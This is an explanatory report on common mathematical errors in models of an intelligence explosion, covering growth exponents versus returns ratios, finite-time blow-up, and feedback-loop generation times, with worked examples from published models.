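# Common mathematical errors in models of an intelligence explosion

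## What these models claim and the mathematics needed to check them

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems take over the research that produces better AI systems, the better systems do that research faster, and progress keeps accelerating. The statistician I. J. Good introduced the idea under that name in 1965, and economists and AI researchers have since modeled it with equations. AI systems already do some of this research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the AI company Anthropic, in which the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

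People use "intelligence explosion" to mean different things. Chan and colleagues mean an acceleration that squeezes years of advances into months or less. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reserve the term for AI capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. A temporary tenfold increase in the pace of progress could meet the first definition but not the second. Two people who disagree about whether an explosion is likely may only be using different definitions.

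A model of an intelligence explosion needs a quantity to track, usually written A, and a rule for how fast A grows. It also needs a loop, which means that the growth of A depends on its current level, because better AI does more of the research. A savings account has all three. The balance is the quantity, the interest rate is the rule, and the loop is that interest accrues on earlier interest. But we don't expect the balance to explode, so the presence of a loop is not enough to predict an explosion. The strength of the loop matters too. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of AI systems that improve themselves, likewise notes that early gains over a few generations of AI do not necessarily imply sustained acceleration.

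Two published answers, both co-written by the economist Basil Halperin, look far apart but are compatible. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) ran a simple simulation in which AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth reached infinity within six years. Cunningham and colleagues put present-day data into their own model and found the loop too weak to sustain an acceleration. They roughly estimate that a one-point rise on an index of AI capabilities raises research productivity by about 9%, when sustaining an acceleration would take 15%. A reader needs some mathematics to see that the results differ because the first paper assumes automation that Cunningham and colleagues do not yet find in the data.

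### Growth rates, doubling times and elasticities

Suppose A is 100 and gains 10 units in a year. Its rate of change, written dA/dt, is 10 units a year. Its growth rate is the rate of change divided by A, here 10% a year. The rate of change can rise while the growth rate falls. This happens when the yearly gain increases by a smaller percentage than A does.

Exponential growth is the case where the rate of change stays in proportion to the level:

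dA/dt = kA

The growth rate is then always k, and every doubling takes the same time, about 0.693 divided by k. At k = 0.10 a year, that is 6.9 years. One can also estimate the doubling time from data. Cunningham and colleagues define A as the inverse of the computing power needed to train an AI to a given level of capability. They note that the computing power needed to train an AI to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. A therefore rose by a factor of 700, which is about 9.5 doublings in seven years, or one every nine months or so.

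That is very fast growth, but it is not an explosion if the doubling time stays at nine months. The question for all of these models is whether the doubling time shrinks as A rises.

An elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when one of its inputs rises by 1% and the others stay the same. If 1% more researchers yield 0.6% more progress, the elasticity is 0.6. For a power function, Y = X^a, the elasticity is the exponent a at every level of X, so the two terms are nearly interchangeable in this literature. For large changes, the percentages can't be scaled up in proportion. With an elasticity of 0.6, doubling the researchers multiplies progress by 2^0.6, or about 1.52, not 1.6.

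### The research equation

Most current models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe technology in general:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, which for AI usually means the efficiency of the software. L is the amount of research labour, and the constant δ (delta) is the productivity of each researcher. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives the standard interpretation of the remaining two symbols.

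The duplication parameter λ (lambda) is the elasticity of progress with respect to research labour. Economists usually take it to be at most 1, because researchers working at the same time repeat each other's work and have to coordinate. At λ = 0.6, ten times the researchers produce about four times the progress.

The idea-difficulty parameter β (beta) captures how much harder improvements become to find. If β = 0.5 and A quadruples, the factor A^(1−β) is multiplied by 4^0.5 = 2, so the same researchers add twice as many units of A a year as before. But A is now four times as large, so its growth rate has halved. In this framework, "ideas are getting harder to find" means that the same researchers produce a lower growth rate, even if their absolute gains keep increasing. The absolute gains shrink only when β exceeds 1.

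With a fixed number of human researchers, any β above zero makes growth slower than exponential. Dividing both sides of the equation by A shows what it would take to keep growth steady:

growth rate of A = δ L^λ A^(−β)

The right-hand side stays constant only if L^λ rises as fast as A^β, which means A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of L. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, a research workforce that grows 5% a year sustains 6% growth in A. Jones therefore concludes that, in the economy as a whole, growth in income per person depends on growth in the number of researchers, and so ultimately on population growth.

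AI changes where the researchers come from. Suppose that AI can do every research task as well as a person. The amount of research labour is then the computing power available to run AI researchers, C, times the efficiency with which the software uses it:

L = C × A

Software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Putting C × A in place of L gives

dA/dt = δ (C A)^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

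If the stock of chips does not change, δ C^λ is just a constant. Everything now depends on the power of A, the growth exponent:

p = 1 + λ − β

Growth is exponential when p = 1. As A rises, the growth rate falls if p is below 1 and increases if p is above 1. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, p is 1.1, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.1, or about 1.07, and takes about 7% less time than the one before.

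Substituting L = C × A assumes that AI researchers need no computing power for experiments and that no tasks are left for people. It also assumes that the AI researchers become more numerous but not more intelligent, so Ord calls the result a labour explosion, and something of a lower bound on what might happen if AI also worked on its own intelligence. Chan and colleagues derive the same exponent for a second case, where the improvements produce more capable systems and A measures the efficiency of training. This requires assuming that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to A, which they call "potentially questionable".

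### Where the equation came from

Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* begins with two early passages, by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam in 1958 and by Good, that describe the acceleration only in words. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff modelled a research community of people and AI in which computing power per dollar doubles faster the larger the community is. Around the turn of the century, Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil linked the growth of knowledge to the speed of computers. In growth economics, Michael Kremer's 1993 model explained the long acceleration of world population by a loop in which more people have more ideas, and better technology feeds more people. Sandberg found that many of these models behave like a single equation, in which the rate of change of knowledge is proportional to knowledge raised to a power φ (phi), which corresponds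 to p above. Recent models of AI mostly take the economists' version and replace the people with AI labour. They are less varied than the earlier models because, as Ord remarks, the computer scientists had used a wider choice of functional forms. Sandberg considers such models useful because "they force us to show our assumptions", and does not ask anyone to take their predictions literally.

### Two meanings of the letter r

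Many authors state the condition for acceleration with the returns ratio λ/β instead of the exponent p. As described above, this ratio is the number of percentage points of growth in A that each point of growth in research labour sustains. The two conditions are equivalent when β is positive. If p = 1 + λ − β is above 1, then λ is larger than β, and dividing by β gives λ/β above 1. If improvements got easier to find, β would be negative and the ratio would have no useful meaning. Cunningham and colleagues use both forms in one paper and derive the ratio condition from the exponent condition by the same two steps.

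The exponent and the ratio differ, though. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, the exponent is 1.1 and the ratio is 1.2. Some authors write r for the exponent and others use it for the ratio.

| Work | Growth exponent, 1 + λ − β | Returns ratio, λ/β |
|---|---|---|
| Ord | r | no symbol |
| Chan and colleagues | no symbol | r |
| Cunningham and colleagues | "total elasticity" | "return to R&D" |
| Sandberg | φ | no symbol |

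From here on, p is always the exponent and r always the ratio. (Other letters wander too: C is computing power for Ord and AI capability for Cunningham and colleagues.)

Mixing up the two meanings changes how fast A grows but never moves a model across the threshold, so the mistake is easy to miss. Suppose the first doubling of A takes a year. With the correct exponent of 1.1, ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold gain, take 7.5 years. Someone who finds "r = 1.2" in one paper and uses it as the exponent in another paper's equation will get 5.8 years.

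The size of the mistake depends on β, because p − 1 = β(r − 1), so p and r are equal when β = 1. Chan and colleagues' worked example uses averages of λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which give 1.39 under either convention. Anyone who tests a formula on those figures will therefore not notice if they have used the wrong convention.

### Three grades of error

Critics of these models tend to call everything they object to an error. In *Probing the Improbable*, a paper on estimates of catastrophic risk, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) proposed examining an argument's background theory, model and calculations separately. They argued that the usual division into uncertainty about the model and uncertainty about its parameters omits calculation mistakes. They thought a one in a thousand chance of error per simple calculation "does not seem unreasonable". A slightly different division is more useful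 for growth models, because the effect of a correction on the conclusion depends on the kind of fault being corrected.

A *wrong derivation* is a step that does not follow from the model's own premises, such as using r as p. Anyone can check such a step, whatever they believe about AI. Correcting it changes the result, though sometimes by too little to matter. For one setting of Solomonoff's model, Sandberg's survey gives 4.62 years until growth passes every finite level, while integrating the same equation exactly gives 4.52 years.

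An *unstated assumption* can determine a model's conclusion even when the algebra is correct. Sceptics and believers both make this error. Sandberg observed that growth economists usually seemed to avoid explosive growth by choosing equations that rule it out, so the absence of an explosion in their results is no evidence against one. Conversely, a modeller who lets growth depend on a power of A will find that exponential growth requires an exponent of exactly 1, which looks like an unlikely coincidence, and that any larger exponent makes A reach infinity in finite time. Ord comments that the assumed functional form then largely determines the result. Stating the assumption fixes the error, but the conclusion then holds only for readers who accept that assumption.

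Using a *poorly known number* in a model is not a mathematical mistake. Chan and colleagues take their estimates of r from an analysis by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of three subfields of AI research. The central values run from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% credible intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21, so in two of the three subfields the data are compatible with both progress that speeds up and progress that fades. The average λ of 1.40 is also a reason for caution, because it would mean that doubling parallel effort multiplies progress by 2.6, while the usual argument about duplicated work puts the ceiling at 2. Better data could resolve these uncertainties, but until then a model should report a range of results.

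Each published case below carries one of these three labels.

### The order of the checks

The checks begin with the shape of the curve and end with how people read forecasts from it. The report then checks one model in full, the timelines forecast behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, and presents the conclusions that still hold.

1. Is growth in the model exponential, or does it reach infinity by a fixed date?
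2. How long does one turn of the feedback loop take, and how far can that time shrink?
3. Do improvements get harder to find faster than AI labour grows?
4. Has the modeller drawn all the feedback loops, and added up their strengths correctly?
5. Does research need an input that AI labour cannot replace?
6. What does A measure, and would another measure or another fitted curve change the answer?
7. Is a condition about the long run standing in for a forecast of the first few years?

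## Telling exponential growth from growth that reaches infinity by a fixed date

The balance of a savings account grows exponentially and never reaches infinity, however long the bank pays interest. In some models of AI progress, though, the modelled quantity A passes every finite level before a fixed date. Mathematicians call this a finite-time blow-up, or a singularity. Writers on AI have used "singularity" for this, for ordinary exponential growth and for a future that people can't foresee, so a reader has to check a model's equation to know which kind of growth it contains.

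### The blow-up integral

Suppose that the rate of change of A depends only on the current level of A:

dA/dt = f(A)

If A is growing by 50 units a year, the next unit takes about a fiftieth of a year. In general, a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level A₀ to some higher level gives the time needed to get there. Carrying the sum on through every higher level gives the time needed to reach infinity:

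t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

A has infinitely many levels to pass through, but the total time this takes can still be finite, just as 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … adds up to 2. If the total time is finite, A reaches infinity at a finite date, t*. If the total increases without limit as more levels are included, A never reaches infinity. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* adds the condition that the growth rate f(A) must stay above zero as A rises, because otherwise A stalls.

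Take f(A) = kA first, with k = 1 per year and A starting at 1. Each tenfold rise in A takes 2.3 years, whatever the level. Reaching infinity would require infinitely many of these rises, so it would take forever. A larger k shortens each rise, but the total time is still infinite, so exponential growth never reaches infinity by a fixed date.

If the power is slightly higher, with f(A) = A^1.1, the time needed to reach a level X is 10 × (1 − X^(−0.1)) years, which approaches 10 years as X rises. Each tenfold rise takes about 21% less time than the one before, and the times add up to 10 years. The curve has a vertical asymptote at year 10, meaning a date that it approaches ever more steeply and never crosses. The difference from the exponential is hard to notice early on, since A is 2.87 after one year, against 2.72 for the exponential. By year 5 the levels are 1,024 and 148, and by year 9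 they are 10 billion and about 8,100.

For any power p above 1, the formula is

t* = A₀^(1−p) / (k(p − 1))

With k = 1 and a starting value of 1, the blow-up date is 1/(p − 1), which is year 20 if p is 1.05 and year 5 if p is 1.2. Because p is poorly known and has a large effect on the date, anyone who quotes a blow-up date should give the range of dates that follows from the range of p.

One function between kA and A^1.1 is A log A, where log is the natural logarithm. If A started at 1, it would never grow, because log 1 is zero, so we start it at e, about 2.72, where the growth rate is again 1. The time needed to reach a level X is now log(log X), which rises very slowly but has no upper limit, so there is no blow-up. The solution is A = e^(e^t), a double exponential, in which the logarithm of A grows exponentially. But if we square the logarithm, so that f(A) = A (log A)², the time needed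 from the same start is 1 − 1/log X, and A reaches infinity after exactly one year.

All four examples begin with the same growth rate. The table gives the years each takes to reach various multiples of its starting level.

| f(A) | Start | 10 times | 1,000 times | 1 million times | 10^100 times | Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2.30 | 6.91 | 13.8 | 230 | never |
| A^1.1 | 1 | 2.06 | 4.99 | 7.49 | 10.0 | year 10 |
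| A log A | e | 1.19 | 2.07 | 2.70 | 5.44 | never |
| A (log A)² | e | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.996 | year 1 |

The double exponential never reaches infinity by a fixed date, but it is far ahead of A^1.1 at every multiple in the table. The A^1.1 curve, which does reach infinity, overtakes it only when both have grown by a factor of about 10^9,565. Whether a curve reaches infinity by a fixed date depends on its growth at arbitrarily high levels, which may have little to do with its growth at the levels anyone cares about.

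### Growth that accelerates forever without blowing up

Suppose that some measure of AI grows at a rate of 10% a month, then 20%, then 30%, and that the pattern continues. The growth rate at month t is 0.1t. Since the growth rate is the slope of log A, log A is 0.05t², and

A = e^(0.05t²)

By month 20, A has risen by a factor of 485 million. That is enormous but finite, and the same is true of every later month. (Compounding the percentages once a month, instead of continuously, gives about 730,000, which is just as finite.)

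The doubling times support the same conclusion. At those growth rates they are 6.9, 3.5, 2.3 and 1.7 months, so they keep falling, but by less each time. In a blow-up produced by a power of A, the doubling time falls linearly to zero. A straight line through 6.9 and 3.5 would reach zero in month 3.

Ord uses this example to argue that the standard equation, dA/dt = kA^p, fails to distinguish growth that is merely faster than exponential from growth that reaches infinity by a fixed date. Any p above 1 gives a blow-up, so the equation allows nothing between exponential growth and an asymptote. A modeller who has only this equation will therefore take rising growth rates as a sign of an approaching asymptote. The algebra is correct, and the error is the unstated assumption that f must be a power of A.

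Economists had already named the two kinds. *Economic growth under transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2020) follows the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues in calling it a Type I growth explosion when the growth rate of output rises without bound over time, and a Type II explosion when output becomes infinite in finite time. The double exponential and e^(0.05t²) are Type I, while A^1.1 and A (log A)² are Type II. The power-law equation cannot produce a Type I explosion.

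This may matter little in practice for models where A changes continuously. Ord concedes that the zone between exponential growth and blow-up is narrow, and that duplicated research or harder ideas could easily push a model out of it. But he also describes how a model could fall within it. If A is the number of AI researchers, and each contributes in proportion to log A because researchers benefit a little from each other's work, their total contribution is proportional to A log A. He then argues that the zone becomes much wider once each turn of the feedback loop takes time, which the next check covers.

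Past measurements can't establish whether growth will reach infinity by a fixed date. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) applies the blow-up integral to AI and proposes that companies use their own records to estimate the elasticity of the rate of improvement with respect to capability, A. Its theorem gives a blow-up if the rate stays above a × A^p, with p greater than 1, at every level beyond some threshold, but records only cover the levels reached so far. If the rate is A log A, growth never reaches infinity in finite time, yet the elasticity is 1 + 1/log A, which is 1.1 at a level of about 22,000. A company that measured 1.1 there could not tell whether its growth would blow up.

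The theorem also contains a wrong derivation. If capability starts below the threshold, Jafari and colleagues' upper limit on the blow-up time is negative. With p = 2, a = 1, a starting capability of 1 and a threshold of 2, it is minus half a year. The formula omits the time needed to reach the threshold. The theorem's assumption doesn't limit that time, since capability could stall at 1.5 and never reach the threshold. Ord's positivity condition applies here too. For capability that starts at or above the threshold, the formula is correct and agrees with the one given earlier.

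Writers disagree about what "explosion" means, as they do about "singularity". Trammell and Korinek would call a double exponential an explosion, whereas Jafari and colleagues describe growth that reaches infinity only in the infinite future as "non explosive". Definitions still differ in the papers of 2026. Ord counts both Type I and Type II growth as explosive, while Cunningham and colleagues count only Type II. Chan and colleagues define an explosion by the speed of growth and not its shape, so a sudden switch from a slow exponential to a fast one could meet their definition.

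### Exponential curves under the name of singularity

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil popularised the term "singularity" with charts of exponential progress in computing. An exponential has no special point, so it is a mistake to infer that the charts lead up to a mathematical singularity, or even to a special date. The bend in the curve moves when one rescales the vertical axis. A commenter on a blog post discussed below remarked that an exponential with a given time constant "looks the same wherever you're standing".

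Kurzweil, the best-known advocate of the singularity, did not make this mistake and expected Type I growth. Ord found that in a 2003 exchange with Hans Moravec and the writer Vernor Vinge, Kurzweil preferred dA/dt = kA log A to equations with powers of A above one because it avoids the asymptote. Kurzweil thought that double-exponential growth was already visible in the long-run data, and that infinite knowledge was hard to get "from a finite world".

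### The exact-exponent argument

Exponential growth requires p to be exactly 1, which looks unlikely, so one might conclude that self-improving AI will either fizzle out or explode.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made an argument of this kind in *Hard Takeoff* (2008). He wrote that when a system's improvements feed back into its ability to improve, progress should either peter out or accelerate violently, and that a soft takeoff would require "an exactly right law of diminishing returns". His *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) describes this as a choice between bottleneck and breakthrough, with a border between them that "need not be wide". He doesn't state either version in terms of p, but the natural translation of the border is exponential growth at p = 1.

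The mathematical premise is correct for a closed loop, but it implies less than it seems to, because a curve can miss the exact exponent and still look exponential for a long time. With k = 1 and a starting value of 1, a thousandfold gain takes 6.9 years at p = 1, 5.8 years at p = 1.05 and 8.3 years at p = 0.95. The p = 1.05 curve reaches infinity in year 20, while the percentage growth rate of the p = 0.95 curve keeps falling, but the two look fairly similar during the thousandfold gain. How close p must be to 1 for growth to look exponential depends on how large a gain is being modeled.

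The premise also fails if some input grows from outside the loop. If the stock of chips grows at a constant rate, the growth rate of A in the research equation from the previous section settles at λ/(1 − p) times the growth rate of chips, for any p below 1. With λ = 0.6 and chips growing 30% a year, A grows 90% a year indefinitely if p = 0.8, and 60% a year if p = 0.7. Neither of these steady exponentials requires a coincidence. Jones's result about human researchers works in the same way. The argument therefore rests on the unstated assumption that nothing outside the loop grows fast enough to matter. Yudkowsky might well accept that assumption openly, since he expects the important gains to come from better algorithms and from computers that an AI can rent at short notice. Someone who expects progress to depend on new hardware for years has no reason to accept it.

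In the comments under *hard takeoff*, a reader called Phil objected that if nobody can calculate the trajectory, nobody can rule out a slow one either. Yudkowsky replied that one can estimate the size of a target without predicting a path, and that AI "will not hit the human timescale keyhole", meaning that it will develop either far too slowly or far too fast to match a human pace. That is a claim about speed, which the shape of the curve doesn't determine, since an exponential can double every minute or every century. Another commenter made a similar point about the growth constant. Phil answered that people do all the work at the start, which ties AI to human timescales for at least the first years.

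The claim about speed doesn't depend on knowing the exact exponent. Yudkowsky argues that if one can't predict a quantity on a wide logarithmic scale, it is unlikely to lie within a factor of three of any particular favorable value. If the possible timescales are spread evenly on that scale over six factors of ten, the chance is about 16%, which is low but not negligible. This figure depends entirely on the assumed width and evenness of the spread, both of which are poorly known.

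Readers of Yudkowsky's 2013 paper could mistake exponential growth for growth that reaches infinity by a fixed date if they confuse his k with p, though he doesn't make this error himself. He illustrates self-improvement with the first nuclear reactor, in which each generation of neutrons was k = 1.0006 times as large as the last, and he describes an "intelligence explosion" as the case where k is much greater than one and the generations are short. A constant k above one gives exponential growth, however fast, while growth reaches infinity by a fixed date when p is above one. The reactor's output doubled every two minutes, and it grew that slowly only because a small share of the neutrons arrive late. If the reactor had reached 1.0006 on the prompt neutrons alone, its output would have doubled every tenth of a second, but the growth would still have been exponential.

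### Sceptics who make the opposite mistake

A toy model that appeals to sceptics goes as follows. Research R accumulates at a rate equal to the AI's intelligence I, and intelligence depends on accumulated research with diminishing returns, so that I = R^(1−ε) for some small positive ε. The solution is

I = (1 + εt)^((1−ε)/ε)

Intelligence then grows only as a power of time. When ε = 1/2, for example, intelligence is the square root of research and grows linearly. Growth is exponential only when ε is zero, which can easily lead to the claim that an intelligence explosion requires a field with no diminishing returns.

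The solution is right, but the step relies on two unstated assumptions. One is that the stock of computers stays fixed. Let K be the number of computers, and let output K × I go equally into research and into building more of them, with I still the square root of R. If K and R both start at 1, they stay equal, and the equation becomes dR/dt = R^1.5, which reaches infinity at t = 2. The diminishing returns that gave a straight line when the stock was fixed therefore give an asymptote when it grows. This requires factories that can expand as fast as output does, so construction would set the pace, and the growth might take years where a software loop would take weeks.

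The toy model's other assumption is that undiminished returns mean each unit of research adds a fixed amount of intelligence. It is just as natural to suppose that each unit adds a fixed percentage, as a trick that makes a program 10% faster does. Intelligence then grows exponentially with the amount of research, and if that intelligence also does the research, it reaches infinity by a fixed date.

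In Yudkowsky's example, computers double in speed for every 18 months of researchers' time, and the researchers themselves run on the computers. The doublings then take 18 months, 9 months, 4.5 months and so on, so speed reaches infinity after 36 months. He also writes the process as a differential equation. Solving it with the same 18 months gives a blow-up after 26 months, which is earlier because the equation speeds up the researchers continuously rather than only after each doubling. He doesn't present either model as a quantitative estimate, and argues only that research should go substantially faster if its results speed up the researchers.

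In 2018 the computer scientist Ed Felten made a different sceptical case in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post for Princeton CITP. He argued that a literal singularity requires growth faster than any exponential, that virtually nothing in nature or human affairs grows that way, and that even such growth doesn't have to produce a singularity. The last point is correct, and many modellers miss it. But in a second CITP post a day later, he wrote that he had "ruled out the possibility of faster-than-exponential growth" and considered only exponentials. If the second post relies on the absence of a literal singularity, its derivation is wrong, because ruling out a blow-up does not rule out Type I growth. To exclude Type I growth as well, Felten needs his claim that virtually nothing has grown faster than exponentially.

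The historical claim is doubtful. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied under the first post that world population once grew at 0.001% a year, then at 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%. At those rates, the doubling time falls from about 69,000 years to 69. According to Ord, Kremer's work on population found a growth rate roughly proportional to the number of people, which corresponds to p = 2. Christiano agreed that growth rates can't rise indefinitely, but thought the useful question was whether the economy has room to reach growth of 10% or 100% a year. He expected most people to count that as a singularity whatever the mathematics.

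Felten's second post also proposes a model of its own, in which the rate of improvement is proportional to log A. He correctly derives that A then grows like t log t, barely faster than a straight line. He chose the logarithm because in computer chess, exponential gains in computing have brought steady linear gains in ratings (whether ratings are the right scale is a question about measurement). Kurzweil's equation has A log A instead of log A, and the extra factor of A turns near-linear growth into a double exponential. In Ord's version of the argument, that factor is the number of AI researchers. So a reader can accept that each AI gets logarithmic returns and still expect rapid acceleration, provided that progress also increases the number of AIs.

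### What an asymptote means

Trammell and Korinek agree that physics seems to forbid infinite output, which is why people sometimes dismiss models with a blow-up. But they point out that physics also forbids eternal exponential growth, and nobody discards exponential models of the economy for that reason. They take seriously the possibility that growth resembles one of these curves until it meets a limit such as land or energy. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects A to actually reach infinity.

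The limit may be undetectable in early data. The standard example is logistic growth, dA/dt = kA − kA²/K, where K is now a ceiling on A. When A is 1% of the ceiling, the second term slows growth by 1%. At half the ceiling it slows growth by half, and at the ceiling growth stops. One can add a similar term to an equation whose solution reaches infinity by a fixed date.

The equation with A^1.1 has its asymptote at year 10. If there is a ceiling at one million, the equation has to fail by about year 7.5, when the uncorrected curve passes that value. If the ceiling is at one thousand, the equation fails by year 5. In both cases, the asymptote marks a date before which some factor missing from the equation must take over, but it doesn't show how high A will be when that happens. Physicists often treat singularities in their equations this way, as Ord notes. Such a model can still be useful, because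 a short stretch of time near the asymptote can cover a large range of capability. With the higher ceiling, A goes from a thousand to roughly a million between years 5 and 7.5.

Correcting this error removes the date of a blow-up inferred from rising growth rates, but it doesn't make growth over the next few years any slower. In the table, replacing A^1.1 with A log A removes the asymptote and brings the millionfold gain forward from year 7.5 to year 2.7. A sceptic who has shown that AI can't become infinitely capable hasn't ruled out a millionfold gain, or plain exponential growth fast enough to matter. Ord gives the example of AI that speeds up research tenfold without changing the shape of the curve, so that each year brings a decade of progress.

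## Checking how long one turn of the feedback loop takes

In the equation dA/dt = f(A), the rate of progress at any moment depends on the level of A at that same moment. If AI researchers make their own software 1% more efficient, research speeds up immediately. In practice, someone has to test a new training method, train a model with it and put that model to work before it can contribute to the next method. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time, a term he borrows from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

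A smooth equation sets the generation time to zero, though modellers usually don't mention this. The assumption is harmless for some purposes, but it can determine whether the model has an asymptote.

### Growth in rounds

Take f(A) = A², with A starting at 1 and time in years. The smooth equation has the solution A = 1/(1 − t), which reaches infinity after one year. Now suppose that improvements arrive in yearly rounds instead, and that each round adds A²:

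A(n+1) = A(n) + A(n)²

The levels are 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. The number of digits roughly doubles with each round, so growth is doubly exponential, and after ten rounds A has 209 digits. But A is finite after any number of rounds, because each round adds a finite amount to a finite number. At the end of year 1, when the smooth curve reaches infinity, A is 2.

A faster-growing f doesn't change this. If each round adds e^A, then A grows like a tower of exponentials that gains a level every round, but Ord points out that A still never reaches infinity in a finite number of rounds.

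### When the rounds get shorter

Rounds need not all take a year, since better AI may also finish its successor sooner. Ord proves a theorem that covers rounds of any length, provided that each one adds a finite amount. A reaches infinity by a fixed date exactly when

- the lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite total, and
- the gains in A from all the rounds add up to infinity.

If the lengths add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds fit in before any given date, so A is finite on that date. If the gains have a finite total, A can never rise above its starting level plus that total. Both conditions are therefore necessary. Now suppose both hold and the lengths add up to four years, so that every round ends before year 4. Because the gains add up without limit, for any finite level, some round takes A past it before year 4.

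A loop that fails one condition doesn't blow up, however well it meets the other. Ord describes a loop whose nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. The lengths 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … add up to infinity, so there is no blow-up. He compares it with a loop whose nth round takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01 years, and adds only 1/n to A. This loop does blow up, because its rounds take about 100.6 years in total and its gains add up to infinity.

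Suppose, however, that both loops start at 1. After four rounds, or a little over two years, the loop without a blow-up has taken A to a number with 620 digits, while the loop with a blow-up has reached 3.1. By year 50, the loop with a blow-up is still only at about 70. The theorem shows whether there is an asymptote, but judging which loop is more dangerous requires comparing the values of A.

### Solomonoff's and Moravec's models

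The best-known shrinking loop comes from Solomonoff. In Ord's simplified version, AI does the work that keeps computers doubling in speed, and the AI runs on those computers. The first doubling takes two years and, as in Yudkowsky's example with 18-month doublings, each later one takes half as long as the one before:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

Both conditions hold, and speed reaches infinity at the end of year 4. But the later rounds are hard to take literally. Someone would have to design, make and install computers twice as fast as the previous ones in about 34 hours for the tenth doubling, and in about two minutes for the twentieth.

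The original model was a smooth one. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that computing power per dollar doubles every four years when only people do the research, and every two years once AI has doubled the size of the research community. Let c be the size of that community relative to its human members, x the computing power per dollar, and R the yearly spending on AI researchers:

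dc/dt = R x

d(log x)/dt = 0.173 c

If the yearly budget would at first buy AI equal to 10% of the human community, Solomonoff's model reaches infinity after 11.11 years. For 100% and 1%, it takes 4.62 and 21.51 years. All three times are about a tenth of a year too long, so the small derivation error in Sandberg's survey goes back to the 1985 paper. A coarse time step would cause an error in this direction, though Solomonoff doesn't explain how he calculated the times. He took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down, and inferred only that the community could grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years of the 10% case. New machines join his community as soon as the money is spent, so his asymptote depends on instant feedback, unlike the one in Ord's version.

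In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) examined how much faster the computers have to get. He let knowledge grow at a rate set by computer speed and tried different assumptions about how speed depended on knowledge. Knowledge grew exponentially when speed was proportional to knowledge, and reached infinity in a finite time when speed rose with the square of knowledge.

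The same contrast appears when progress comes in rounds. Suppose the first round takes a year and the nth generation of machines is n times as fast as the first, so that the nth round takes 1/n years. The total is 2.9 years after 10 rounds, 7.5 after a thousand and 14.4 after a million, and it grows without limit. If the nth generation is instead n² times as fast, the total is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which approaches 1.64 years. In Solomonoff's case speeds double with every generation, but the total can be finite even if they grow more slowly than that.

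In 1999 Moravec guessed that growth in the gap between these two cases would be too fast to compute, but in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003) he found that it was slower, the double exponential described in the previous section. The boundary is the same for rounds as for smooth equations, because adding up the lengths of rounds is the step-by-step counterpart of the blow-up integral. Machines that speed up as n log n are slightly too slow for a blow-up in finite time, and n (log n)² is fast enough.

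### Why doubling times can't replace generation times

Forecasters usually quote doubling times, which are easier to observe. The doubling time during a round is the length of the round divided by the number of doublings in it. In the loop with yearly rounds that add A², it is 12 months in the first round, then 7.6, 4.3, 2.2 and 1.1 months, and it keeps halving. That looks like Solomonoff's series. The doubling times add up to about 28 months, but by month 28 the loop has completed only two rounds and A is 6, so it would be a mistake to read the sum as the date of a blow-up.

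The derivation is wrong because it counts one doubling per round, when the fifth round alone contains almost eleven. Ord therefore tests for super-exponential growth by checking whether the doubling time shrinks to zero, and tests for a blow-up using only the generation time.

Even in a smooth model, "doubling time" is ambiguous. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) work through an example with a doubling time of 4.5 months and p = 1.39, which comes from Chan and colleagues' averages. If the 4.5 months describes the growth rate at the start, the blow-up comes after 16.7 months. If it is the time A actually takes to double, the blow-up comes after 19.0 months, because growth accelerates during the doubling and the starting rate must therefore be lower.

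### Delays in continuous time

A model doesn't need discrete rounds to include the generation time. One can let the rate of change depend on the level of A some time T ago:

dA/dt = f(A(t − T))

If T is one year, this year's progress depends only on last year's levels of A. Those levels were finite, so A is finite at the end of this year, and the same reasoning applies to each later year. A therefore can't blow up with a fixed delay, whatever f is. For f(A) = A², with A at 1 until the start, A reaches 2, 4.3 and 13.3 after one, two and three years. Without the delay, A would be infinite after one year. As with rounds, A can still blow up if the delay shrinks towards zero fast enough.

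Li and colleagues analysed a version of the research equation in which AI labour takes a fixed time to reach the laboratory. Any delay prevents the blow-up. When the returns ratio r is above 1, growth is still doubly exponential, and log A is eventually multiplied by r during each delay. With r = 1.39 and a six-month delay, the number of digits in A nearly doubles every year.

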